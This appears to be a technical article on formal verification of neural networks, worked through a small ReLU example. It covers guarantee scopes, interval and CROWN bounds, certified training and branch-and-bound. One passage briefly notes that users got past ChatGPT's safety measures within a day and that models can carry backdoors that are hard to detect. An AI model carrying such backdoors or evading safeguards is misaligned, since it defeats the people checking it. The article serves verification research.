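# Formal verification of AI behaviour: guarantees for all inputs, for reasonable inputs and under a specified strategy

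## What the three claims say and how they are related

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Researchers now apply the same methods to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI systems. Neural networks suit these methods in one respect, because a network, however opaque its workings, is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by fixed arithmetic. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "car". The claim that changing any single pixel would leave that label the same is either true or false, and one can try to prove or disprove it.

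Every formal proof about an AI system's behaviour covers some set of inputs, and much of the proof's value depends on which set. The set may contain every input the system can receive, only the inputs somebody judged reasonable for the intended use, or only those produced by one stated procedure, such as a test routine or a model of an opponent's behaviour. People describe all three kinds of proof as guarantees about the system, although they support quite different conclusions.

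### A system, a property and a verifier

An AI system can be written as a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). For an image classifier, x is the list of pixel values and f(x) is the label. If the system remembers earlier inputs, x can stand for the whole history, and if it draws random numbers, x can include them. The input domain is the set of inputs that a claim covers. A property P, often called the specification, is a precise condition that the output must meet. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) expresses the domain and property as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. It gives a deliberately trivial example in which the function is f(x) = x, the precondition is that x lies within 0.1 of 1, and the postcondition is that the result is at least 1. The input 0.99 meets the precondition but yields 0.99, so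 the property fails. An input in the domain whose output violates the property is called a counterexample.

A verifier is a program that takes the system, the domain and the property and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means no counterexample exists. "Violated" comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means the program stopped without a result or ran out of time. Many tools encode the conditions a counterexample would have to meet, then search for an input that meets them all or a proof that none does.

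Outsiders can check a "violated" result far more easily than a "proved" one, because they need only run the system on the counterexample. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers relies on this, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reported a violation, and the organisers decide by running the network on its counterexample.

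A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "proved" or "violated". A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. A program that answers "proved" after a thousand tests find no violation is unsound, even if it is often right. *Vehicle* (2022), which describes a link between network verifiers and theorem provers, divides existing tools into those that are both sound and complete and faster ones that are only sound. The faster tools may fail to prove a property that is true.

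Definitions differ a little between papers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers verifiers that can only accept or reject, so an incomplete one raises false alarms because it must reject whatever it cannot prove. Soundness matters more than completeness for a guarantee, and it depends on the code as well as the mathematics. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of test problems for verifiers, starts from the observation that a rigorous design can have a faulty implementation. If only one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the reported result is correct.

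### The three claims

Let X be the set of all inputs the system can receive, and let R be a subset of X chosen to contain the inputs that will plausibly occur. Let σ be a strategy, meaning a rule that produces the next input and may depend on chance and on earlier outputs: xₜ₊₁ = σ(x₁, f(x₁), …, xₜ, f(xₜ)). The three claims are as follows.

- Exhaustive claim: for every x in X, P(x, f(x)) holds.
- Reasonable-domain claim: for every x in R, P(x, f(x)) holds.
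- Specified-strategy claim: when σ produces the inputs x₁, …, x_T, the probability that P fails at least once is at most δ.

An exhaustive claim must hold for even the worst input, however odd. A colour image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256³⁰⁰ values, roughly 10⁷²². Nearly all of them look like static, and an exhaustive claim about an image classifier covers those too. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) defines certainty by the highest error probability over all inputs, and conjectures that no system open to the full variety of real-world data can reach maximum certainty.

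A reasonable-domain claim is that if the input lies in R, the property holds. The claim gives no information about what the system will do outside R, so a failure there does not refute it. Engineers who rely on such a claim therefore need a way to detect when an input falls outside R. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose looking for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the property and that the system can monitor while it runs. They acknowledge that the weakest sufficient assumption, which would give the widest guarantee, may be too hard to monitor. The designers must then settle for a stronger assumption and a smaller R.

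A specified-strategy claim includes the strategy, the number of steps T and the tolerated probability δ, so changing any of them makes a new claim. If the strategy is deterministic and δ = 0, the claim is just that the property holds at each input the strategy visits. Everyday safety statistics are often claims of this kind that leave the strategy unstated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that completes a million miles without an intervention. One may conclude that its failure rate in the same operating conditions is probably below one in a million miles, but other drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. That would change the strategy that generates the car's inputs, even though the car is the same.

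The labels exhaustive, reasonable-domain and specified-strategy are descriptive, because the three claims have no standard names. The input domain also goes by several names, including "input specification" in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) and "input region" in *SoundnessBench*. The nearest standard terms are ISO/IEC's local and global robustness. Local robustness covers inputs near one sample input, such as all rotations of one car photograph by up to 5 degrees. Global robustness holds "over all possible inputs", but the same clause allows engineers to specify a global property by listing the valid input values expected in deployment, as they might for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. "Global" can therefore mean an exhaustive claim or a reasonable-domain claim, and readers have to check the listed values to tell which.

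### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common non-linear operation in neural networks. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The property is that y is at most 1.5.

Three cases cover all inputs in the square. If x₁ is at least as large as |x₂|, neither bracket is negative, x₂ cancels, and y = 2x₁. If x₁ is between −|x₂| and |x₂|, only one bracket contributes and y = x₁ + |x₂|. If x₁ is below −|x₂|, y = 0.

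The exhaustive claim is false because the output is 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. From the formulas, this is the maximum over the square.

Now let the reasonable set R contain the inputs with x₁ at most 0.5. In the first case y is at most 1, and in the second it is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The reasonable-domain claim is therefore true, but y reaches the limit of 1.5 at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, so the claim would fail if R extended to x₁ = 0.51. A sound verifier can fail to prove the claim. If it bounds the two ReLU terms separately, it gets a maximum of 1.5 for each, adds them to get 3, and returns "unknown", because this method does not account for the fact that x₂ cannot be 1 and −1 at once.

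For the specified-strategy claim, suppose the strategy holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁ from 0 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The outputs rise from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, and the property holds throughout. The last two inputs, with x₁ at 0.6 and 0.7, lie outside the reasonable set, so the result for R does not cover them. If the strategy holds x₂ at 1 instead, the outputs rise from 1 to 1.7, and the property fails at those same two values of x₁.

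A random strategy gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose each input is drawn uniformly from the whole square. The region where y exceeds 1.5 has area 9/16 out of 4, so one draw violates the property with probability 9/64, about 14%. The claim "one uniform draw fails with probability at most 0.15" is therefore true. For ten draws, the probability of at least one violation is 78%.

### Which claim implies which

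If the property holds on all of X, it holds on every subset of X, so the exhaustive claim implies every reasonable-domain claim. It also implies every specified-strategy claim, since a strategy can only produce inputs that the system can receive.

Deriving a specified-strategy claim from a reasonable-domain claim requires the extra premise that the strategy stays inside R. In the example, the run with x₂ = 1 satisfies the property as long as x₁ is at most 0.5 and violates it at the first step outside R. If the probability that the strategy ever leaves R is at most η, then the property fails with probability at most η, because a run that never leaves R cannot contain a violation. The reasonable-domain proof does not provide η, so it has to be established separately.

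None of these implications runs backwards. The claim for x₁ at most 0.5 is true while the exhaustive claim is false. To see that a strategy claim does not establish a claim about the set around it, enlarge R to all inputs with x₁ at most 0.7. The run with x₂ = 0 now stays inside R and never violates the property, yet R contains the point x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 1, where y is 1.7. The run visited eight points, and the property's behaviour at eight points does not determine its behaviour at the others. (A strategy that visits every member of a finite set is the exception, and it amounts to checking the set by enumeration.)

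The order is also partial because neither the claim about the run with x₂ = 0 that reaches 0.7 nor the reasonable-domain claim for x₁ at most 0.5 implies the other, though both are true. The same can happen with two reasonable-domain claims, because their reasonable sets can overlap without either containing the other. Anyone can make a reasonable-domain claim true by shrinking R, to a single harmless input if necessary, so the statement that a system "satisfies its specification on the reasonable domain" conveys little unless the reader knows R.

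All three claims can be stated in terms of strategies for choosing inputs. The exhaustive claim is true exactly when the property never fails under any strategy, because a single bad input x would make it fail under the strategy "always submit x". The reasonable-domain claim is true exactly when the property never fails under any strategy confined to R. Proofs over sets matter so much against an adversary because an adversary will not keep to the strategy in the certificate, and a proof over a set holds for every way of choosing inputs from it.

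### The extent of a claim and the strength of the evidence

The size of a claim's domain is separate from the quality of the evidence for it. An engineer may have a proof about a tiny domain, or only a loose statistical estimate or a feeling about an enormous one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, compares the main sources of evidence. Testing and simulation are widely used but provide no formal guarantee. Formal verification provides one, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, which seldom have an exact formula. Statistical verification handles uncertainty better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

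*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for deciding when to admit AI-generated work into safety-critical projects, ranks proof above a statistical guarantee only where both concern the same formal requirement. In that case, a sound verifier accepts no artefact that breaks the requirement, so it satisfies any statistical limit on errors, although it may also reject most of the good artefacts. A proof of a narrow requirement is not stronger than a statistical guarantee for a broad one. The same reasoning applies to input domains, which statistical certificates also have. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a certificate for regulators that sets a bound δ on the failure probability over a defined operational domain, and states that the certificate does not cover inputs outside that domain.

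There is no agreed scale for the strength of evidence alone. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) compare the situation to evidence-based medicine before it had standard hierarchies of evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on eleven levels, from 0 to 10, as part of a wider programme for AI systems with formal guarantees about their effects on the world. The right-hand column below applies each level to the example network.

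| Level | What the verifier provides | On the example network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An assurance that y "stays small" |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Somebody tries a few points |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, open to audit and comparable across systems | The same hundred points for every version of the network |
| 3 | Tests from a template with random contents | x₂ fixed at −1, 0 or 1, and x₁ random |
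| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool picks new inputs in the light of earlier outputs | The tool moves towards points where y was high |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also reads internal states and tries to flip them | The tool looks for points where each ReLU switches on or off |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Endless random draws from the whole square |
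| 7 | The coverage of level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing, perhaps with the most suspect areas first | The tool follows the slope of y uphill, then works through the rest |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much a finite run has covered | A statement that the search has covered 97% of the region x₁ ≤ 0.5 |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is 0 | A machine proof that y ≤ 1.5 whenever x₁ ≤ 0.5 |
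| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check | The argument by three cases given above |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees begin at level 8. Below that level, when a search finds no failure, the verifier cannot tell whether none exists or the search has not reached it yet. At levels 6 and 7, coverage is complete only after infinite time. To show why this gap matters, they point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also cite a theoretical result that someone can give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. At level 8, a finite run comes with a statement of what remains unexamined. At level 9, the true failure probability is no higher than the stated one, so the user does not have to account for the unexamined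 part separately.

The distinction between levels 7 and 8 is easy to defend, but level 8 gives less assurance against an adversary than its rank suggests. An unexamined 3% of the domain may matter little if inputs arrive at random, but an adversary who can find that 3% will choose every input from it. Level 9 is broad because it includes both a proof that failure is impossible and a sound upper bound of, say, 40% on the probability of failure, which gives little reassurance. Such a bound also requires a distribution or strategy for the inputs, since the probability of failure is undefined without one.

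The difference between levels 9 and 10 is small when the evidence is a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people don't need to follow the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it and a program of a few hundred lines can do the checking. People only need to understand that program. This also removes much of the worry about faulty verifiers, as long as the verifier writes its proof in a form that an independent checker can read.

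The scale ranks the evidence for a claim but does not specify which inputs the claim must cover. A proof that y = 0 at the single input (0, 0) therefore reaches level 9. Testing uniform random draws from the whole square and only counting the failures ranks near the bottom, although twenty draws have a 95% chance of exposing the violation.

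## Computing guaranteed bounds over a set of inputs

The example network's square contains infinitely many points, so a program that tests them one by one would never finish. Bound propagation instead does arithmetic on whole sets. It starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every input in the domain. At each layer, it computes another simple shape that contains every value the layer could produce from the previous shape. The final shape contains every possible output, so if the property holds throughout that shape, it holds for every input in the domain.

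The final shape usually also contains values that the network never outputs. A relaxation is a description that includes all of a network's true behaviour and possibly more, and it is called tight if it includes little more. The methods below differ mainly in how tight their relaxations are and how much computation they need.

Many properties can be expressed as a bound on a single number. The property y ≤ 1.5 is already in this form. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so its label stays the same if the correct label's score minus each rival's score remains positive. The verifier must therefore compute a lower bound on each difference.

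### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method records only a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each number in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. A linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, then changes them as follows:

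μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, so that l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′.

Here |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. The radius uses absolute values because a negative weight only swaps which end of the input's interval gives the worst case. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its bounds are l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

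In the example, x₁ and x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 2, so each lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, each term lies between 0 and 2, and their total y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but twice the true maximum, because the interval calculation again allows x₂ to be 1 in one term and −1 in the other.

Gowal and colleagues reduce this kind of error at the end of a classifier by merging the subtraction of scores into the last linear layer before they compute bounds. If the program bounded two scores separately and then subtracted the bounds, whatever the scores have in common would not cancel.

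### Linear relaxation and the backward pass

A tighter method bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of constants, so that x₂ can still cancel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the version called CROWN. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear and introduce no error. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU has a bend inside the range, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

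az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where a can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope a can be chosen. Zhang and colleagues choose a = 1 when u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method required the two lines to be parallel. Dropping that requirement let the verifier certify neighbourhoods up to 26% larger.

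CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes those sums, collects terms and repeats until only the original inputs remain. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines.

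The last step is easy because a linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner. That maximum is the value at the centre plus the sum over all inputs of the coefficient's absolute value times the input's radius. Drawing the lines requires the range [l, u] of every hidden neuron, which the program computes by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows as m²n³. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

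In the example, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The variable x₂ has cancelled, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3.

### Optimising the slopes

The lower bound depends on the choice of slope. In the example, the rule of Zhang and colleagues sets a = 1 for both ReLUs, which gives y ≥ 2x₁ and hence y ≥ −2. This is worse than the interval bound of 0, so linear relaxation is not always tighter than intervals, even though it retains more information.

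α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced to speed up exact solvers, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes the bound, works out how a small change in each slope would affect it, moves the slopes in the direction that improves it, and repeats. This is the gradient method that engineers use to train networks, applied to the proof instead of the weights. With slopes a₁ and a₂ in the example, the lower bound is −2 times the larger slope, so the search moves both slopes from 1 towards 0 and the bound rises from −2 to 0, the true minimum. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so a search that stops early can produce a loose bound but never a false one.

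The upper bound stays at 3 because both ReLUs have positive weights in y, so the calculation never uses their lower lines. In a deeper network, the lower lines affect upper bounds wherever a later weight is negative. The slopes also affect the ranges of neurons in the middle of the network. α,β-CROWN, the tool ranked first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), optimises the intermediate and final bounds together. The slopes take up a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) found in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that when the verifier also splits the problem into cases, storing the slopes limits the size of the problem more than storing the network's weights does.

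### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers pass a richer shape, such as a zonotope, forwards through the network. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a coefficient, so linear layers preserve their correlation exactly. Each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive is approximated by a linear function, with a new coefficient to cover the error. In the example, the standard construction replaces ReLU(z) with z/2 + 0.5 plus or minus 0.5. The sum is then x₁ + 1 plus or minus 1, which lies between −1 and 3.

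A star set also has a centre and directions, but its coefficients can satisfy any list of linear inequalities. This lets the set follow the upper line and both extreme lower lines of each ReLU at once, although finding a bound then requires solving an optimisation problem. Star sets can be exact if the program divides the set in two at each bend. The resulting sets together describe every output, and NNV, a tool based on star sets, can use them to construct the complete set of counterexamples. According to the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV starts with a coarse approximation and uses exact analysis only if needed. Two other tools in that competition, CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes.

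| Method on the full square | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| CROWN with both lower slopes at 1 | −2 | 3 |
| α-CROWN | 0 | 3 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| Star set without splitting | 0 | 3 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

### Why the bounds are loose

The interval bound is 4 instead of 3 because it treats the two sums as independent, though both depend on x₂. The remaining gap between 3 and 2 also comes from a lost correlation. When x₁ = 1, neither sum can be negative, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and y is 2. But CROWN's upper lines must also cover inputs down to −2, so at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each line gives 1.5, while each ReLU outputs 1.

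More computation does not close this gap as long as the verifier relaxes each ReLU separately. In the example, the largest y that satisfies all the line constraints is still 3. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) solved the corresponding problem exactly for real image classifiers, using more than 22 CPU-years of computation. The exact solutions were not much better than the bounds from fast methods, and a large gap remained between what the verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Salman, Yang and colleagues took this as evidence of a barrier for this whole class of methods.

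*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier by relaxing each ReLU together with the individual inputs that feed it, instead of only their sum. This happens to give the exact answer in the example. Since x₁ is at most 1, the first term is at most 1 + x₂ and the second is at most 1 − x₂, so y is at most 2. In real networks, however, a neuron with many inputs has exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the verifier must select the useful ones.

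Looseness grows with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's excess. Suppose a network repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers by their sum and difference. Two such steps exactly double the original numbers, but interval arithmetic multiplies their bounds by four. After ten steps, inputs between −1 and 1 really lie between −32 and 32, while the intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024. (CROWN would be exact here, since there are no ReLUs.)

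Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared CROWN with a version that used intervals for some of the hidden neurons, on networks that classify handwritten digits. With two layers, the lower bounds agreed almost perfectly. With four layers they differed by up to 5.64, and with six by up to 792. CROWN's own bounds also loosen with depth, but more slowly. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −w to w, CROWN's linear upper bound is w/2 too high at the bend, so overestimating the range in one layer produces a larger error in the next.

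### What "unknown" means

These methods return "unknown" whenever the bound does not prove the claim, whether the claim is true or false. The claim y ≤ 1.5 is false on the full square, where CROWN's bound is 3. It is true on the reasonable domain, where x₁ is at most 0.5, but CROWN's bound there is about 2.14. Both bounds exceed 1.5, so the answer is "unknown" in both cases.

Small domains are easier to verify because fewer ReLUs have an input range that includes zero, where the function bends. For example, if x₁ is within 0.2 of 0.5 and x₂ is within 0.2 of 0, both sums lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. CROWN finds that y = 2x₁, which is at most 1.4, and proves the claim. Intervals give an upper bound of 1.8, which is too high to prove it. This is partly why local robustness around a single image is the most common target for verifiers.

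The methods are sound because each shape contains every output the layer can produce. They are incomplete because, when a bound fails to prove the property, they have no further step guaranteed to settle the question. The verifier can test the network at a point where the bound is highest, and on the full square this finds a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. On the reasonable domain, the bound is highest at x₁ = 0.5, where y never exceeds 1.5, so the test finds no counterexample and the property is neither proved nor disproved. A complete verifier would then split the domain into cases.

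The proofs that these bounds are sound usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that a network's actual output may differ slightly from the output that many verifiers analyse, which matters when a value lies very close to the limit. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds, but with other tools, a bound of 1.4999999 against a limit of 1.5 deserves some suspicion.

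### Training networks to have tight bounds

Engineers can also change the network so that cheap bounds become tight, which is called certified training. Gowal and colleagues train a classifier to minimise

L = κ ℓ(z) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ),

where ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong or hesitant classifications and z is the list of scores for the original image. The list ẑ contains worst-case scores over all permitted changes to the image: the lower interval bound for the correct label and the upper bounds for the others. Training begins with κ = 1 and no permitted change, then gradually gives more weight to the second term and enlarges the permitted change to its target size, ε.

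The resulting networks are much easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, so every colour value could change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Intervals alone failed to certify 68.44% of the test images, while an exact solver that needs far more computation, run with a time limit, failed on 67.96%. Intervals were nearly as good as exact analysis for this network, although they would be useless for an ordinary network of the same size.

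Oddly, training with tighter relaxations such as CROWN's usually gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives two explanations from earlier research: that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth and so harder to minimise, and that only interval training makes a network's bounds tighter as they pass through its layers. Interval training is also fast. On a small digit classifier, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method based on linear relaxation.

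Training with a penalty on interval bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A likely reason is that interval arithmetic ignores cancellations. In the example network, x₂ cancels between the two terms, but interval arithmetic counts it twice. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using such cancellations, even when they would help it classify correctly.

Recent methods reduce the penalty by combining interval bounds with adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images found by an attack. The mixed objective no longer gives an upper bound on the worst case, but the guarantee is unaffected because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. Melis and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network on adversarial examples alone, then trained a certified "student" of the same design to imitate it while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. Their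 certified accuracy is the share of evaluation images for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label under every permitted change.

| Images and permitted change | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
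| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The loss of accuracy is negligible for digits but severe for photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points, and the verifier still certifies barely a third of the images. The total loss is larger than the table shows, because making the teachers resistant to attacks had already reduced their accuracy. The teacher for 8/255 is 15 points less accurate than the one for 2/255.

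In return, the verifier can prove that the student is robust on many images. For each teacher, it failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Yet at 2/255 the CIFAR-10 teacher withstood a standard set of attacks on 72.41% of images, compared with 68.39% for the student, so the teacher is the better choice for someone concerned only with known attacks. The student's certified accuracy of 65.08% also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the permitted change. Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one image, so a new image needs a new proof.

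Better tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 training configurations per method and benchmark and compared the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP method gained nearly 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result. But at 8/255, they found only marginal progress since interval training began. SortNet, a specialised architecture, does better at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 40.39%, but it falls well behind on the other photographic benchmarks.

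Published figures in this field are probably somewhat too high. Researchers commonly choose their training settings by results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings on separate CIFAR-10 images, every method did worse on the test set.

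## Exact verification by case splitting, and the size of network it reaches

A ReLU network is linear on any part of its domain where each ReLU is either always on or always off, and the maximum of a linear function is easy to compute exactly. Complete verifiers use this fact in a method called branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose to settle a claim, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes new bounds for each. It closes every case whose bound proves the claim and splits the others again.

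### Branch and bound on the example network

On the full square, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a maximum of 2, so the claim that y is at most 2.5 is true. But linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, so it returns "unknown".

The verifier splits the first ReLU. If it is off, it contributes 0, and y equals the second ReLU, whose upper line (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 never exceeds 2. This closes the case, although the second ReLU could still be on or off. If the first ReLU is on, it equals x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes

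y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1,

which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. That is no better than before, so the verifier splits the second ReLU too. With both on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. No case remains open, and the claim is proved.

The same splits prove the claim that y is at most 1.5 where x₁ is at most 0.5, which bound propagation alone left undecided.

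| Case | Upper bound on the full square | Upper bound where x₁ ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | 2.14 |
| First ReLU off | 2 | 1.5 |
| First ReLU on | 3 | 2.14 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 |
| First on, second off | 2 | 1.5 |

If a claim is false, the search ends in a counterexample. The method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once the verifier has fixed each one as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear function with linear constraints, and standard algorithms solve such problems exactly.

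A verifier can also split the inputs, for instance by halving the range of x₁. This works well for networks with few inputs. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Case splitting is complete only if the splits remove every source of looseness. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, compare two runs of a network to check that similar inputs never produce very different outputs. They split on whether a neuron's input is higher in the first run or the second. On 817 test problems this worked better than splitting individual ReLUs, but the method is incomplete, because knowing which run has the higher input does not determine whether the ReLU is on in either run.

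### Choosing which ReLU to split

A poor choice of which ReLU to split near the top of the tree makes the verifier repeat much of the same work in both branches. α,β-CROWN's standard rule ranks the undecided ReLUs with a quickly computed score, tries a split on each of the best candidates and keeps the one that helps most. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks two splits ahead near the top of the tree, where a good choice saves the most work, and then returns to a faster rule.

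Davis and colleagues score a split in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, by how many other ReLUs it settles. If it settles a ReLUs in one branch and b in the other, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). Settling five in each branch scores about 2.3, while settling nine and one scores about 0.8, because the second branch would be almost as hard as the original problem. If a trial split shows that another ReLU is on in both branches, that ReLU must be on everywhere, so the verifier never has to split it. They report that looking ahead with these trial splits solves up to 57% more problems.

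### From Reluplex to β-CROWN

The solver-based approach began with Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first lets them take values that do not match. It then repairs the mismatched pairs one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when that ReLU keeps needing repair. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

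Another approach hands the problem to a general optimiser. Suppose a ReLU has input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and output v. A variable d that can only be 0 or 1 then describes it exactly:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ ud, v ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These inequalities force v = z when d = 1 and v = 0 when d = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, they allow everything under CROWN's upper line, so the relaxation is the same problem without the requirement that d be a whole number. α,β-CROWN still uses this formulation for smaller networks.

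Both approaches must solve a system of linear inequalities for every case, which is slow when there are many thousands of cases. Running CROWN on each case is faster, but it does not use the condition that defines the case. When both ReLUs in the example are on, y = 2x₁, and CROWN gives a lower bound of −2 because it considers the whole square. But both ReLUs are on only where x₁ is at least |x₂|, so y cannot be negative.

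β-CROWN includes such conditions in the bound itself. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on some function g in the case z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, g − βz is at most g throughout that case. The minimum of g − βz over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound on g, and finding it takes only the usual linear arithmetic. (For a ReLU that is off, the sign of the new term changes.) The case with both ReLUs on has two conditions, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Giving each the same weight β yields

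2x₁ − β(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) = 2(1 − β)x₁.

As β rises from 0 to 1, the minimum rises from −2 to 0, which is the true value. A gradient search adjusts the βs together with CROWN's slopes. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, a graphics processor (GPU) can then bound thousands of cases at once by matrix multiplication, without solving a linear program for each.

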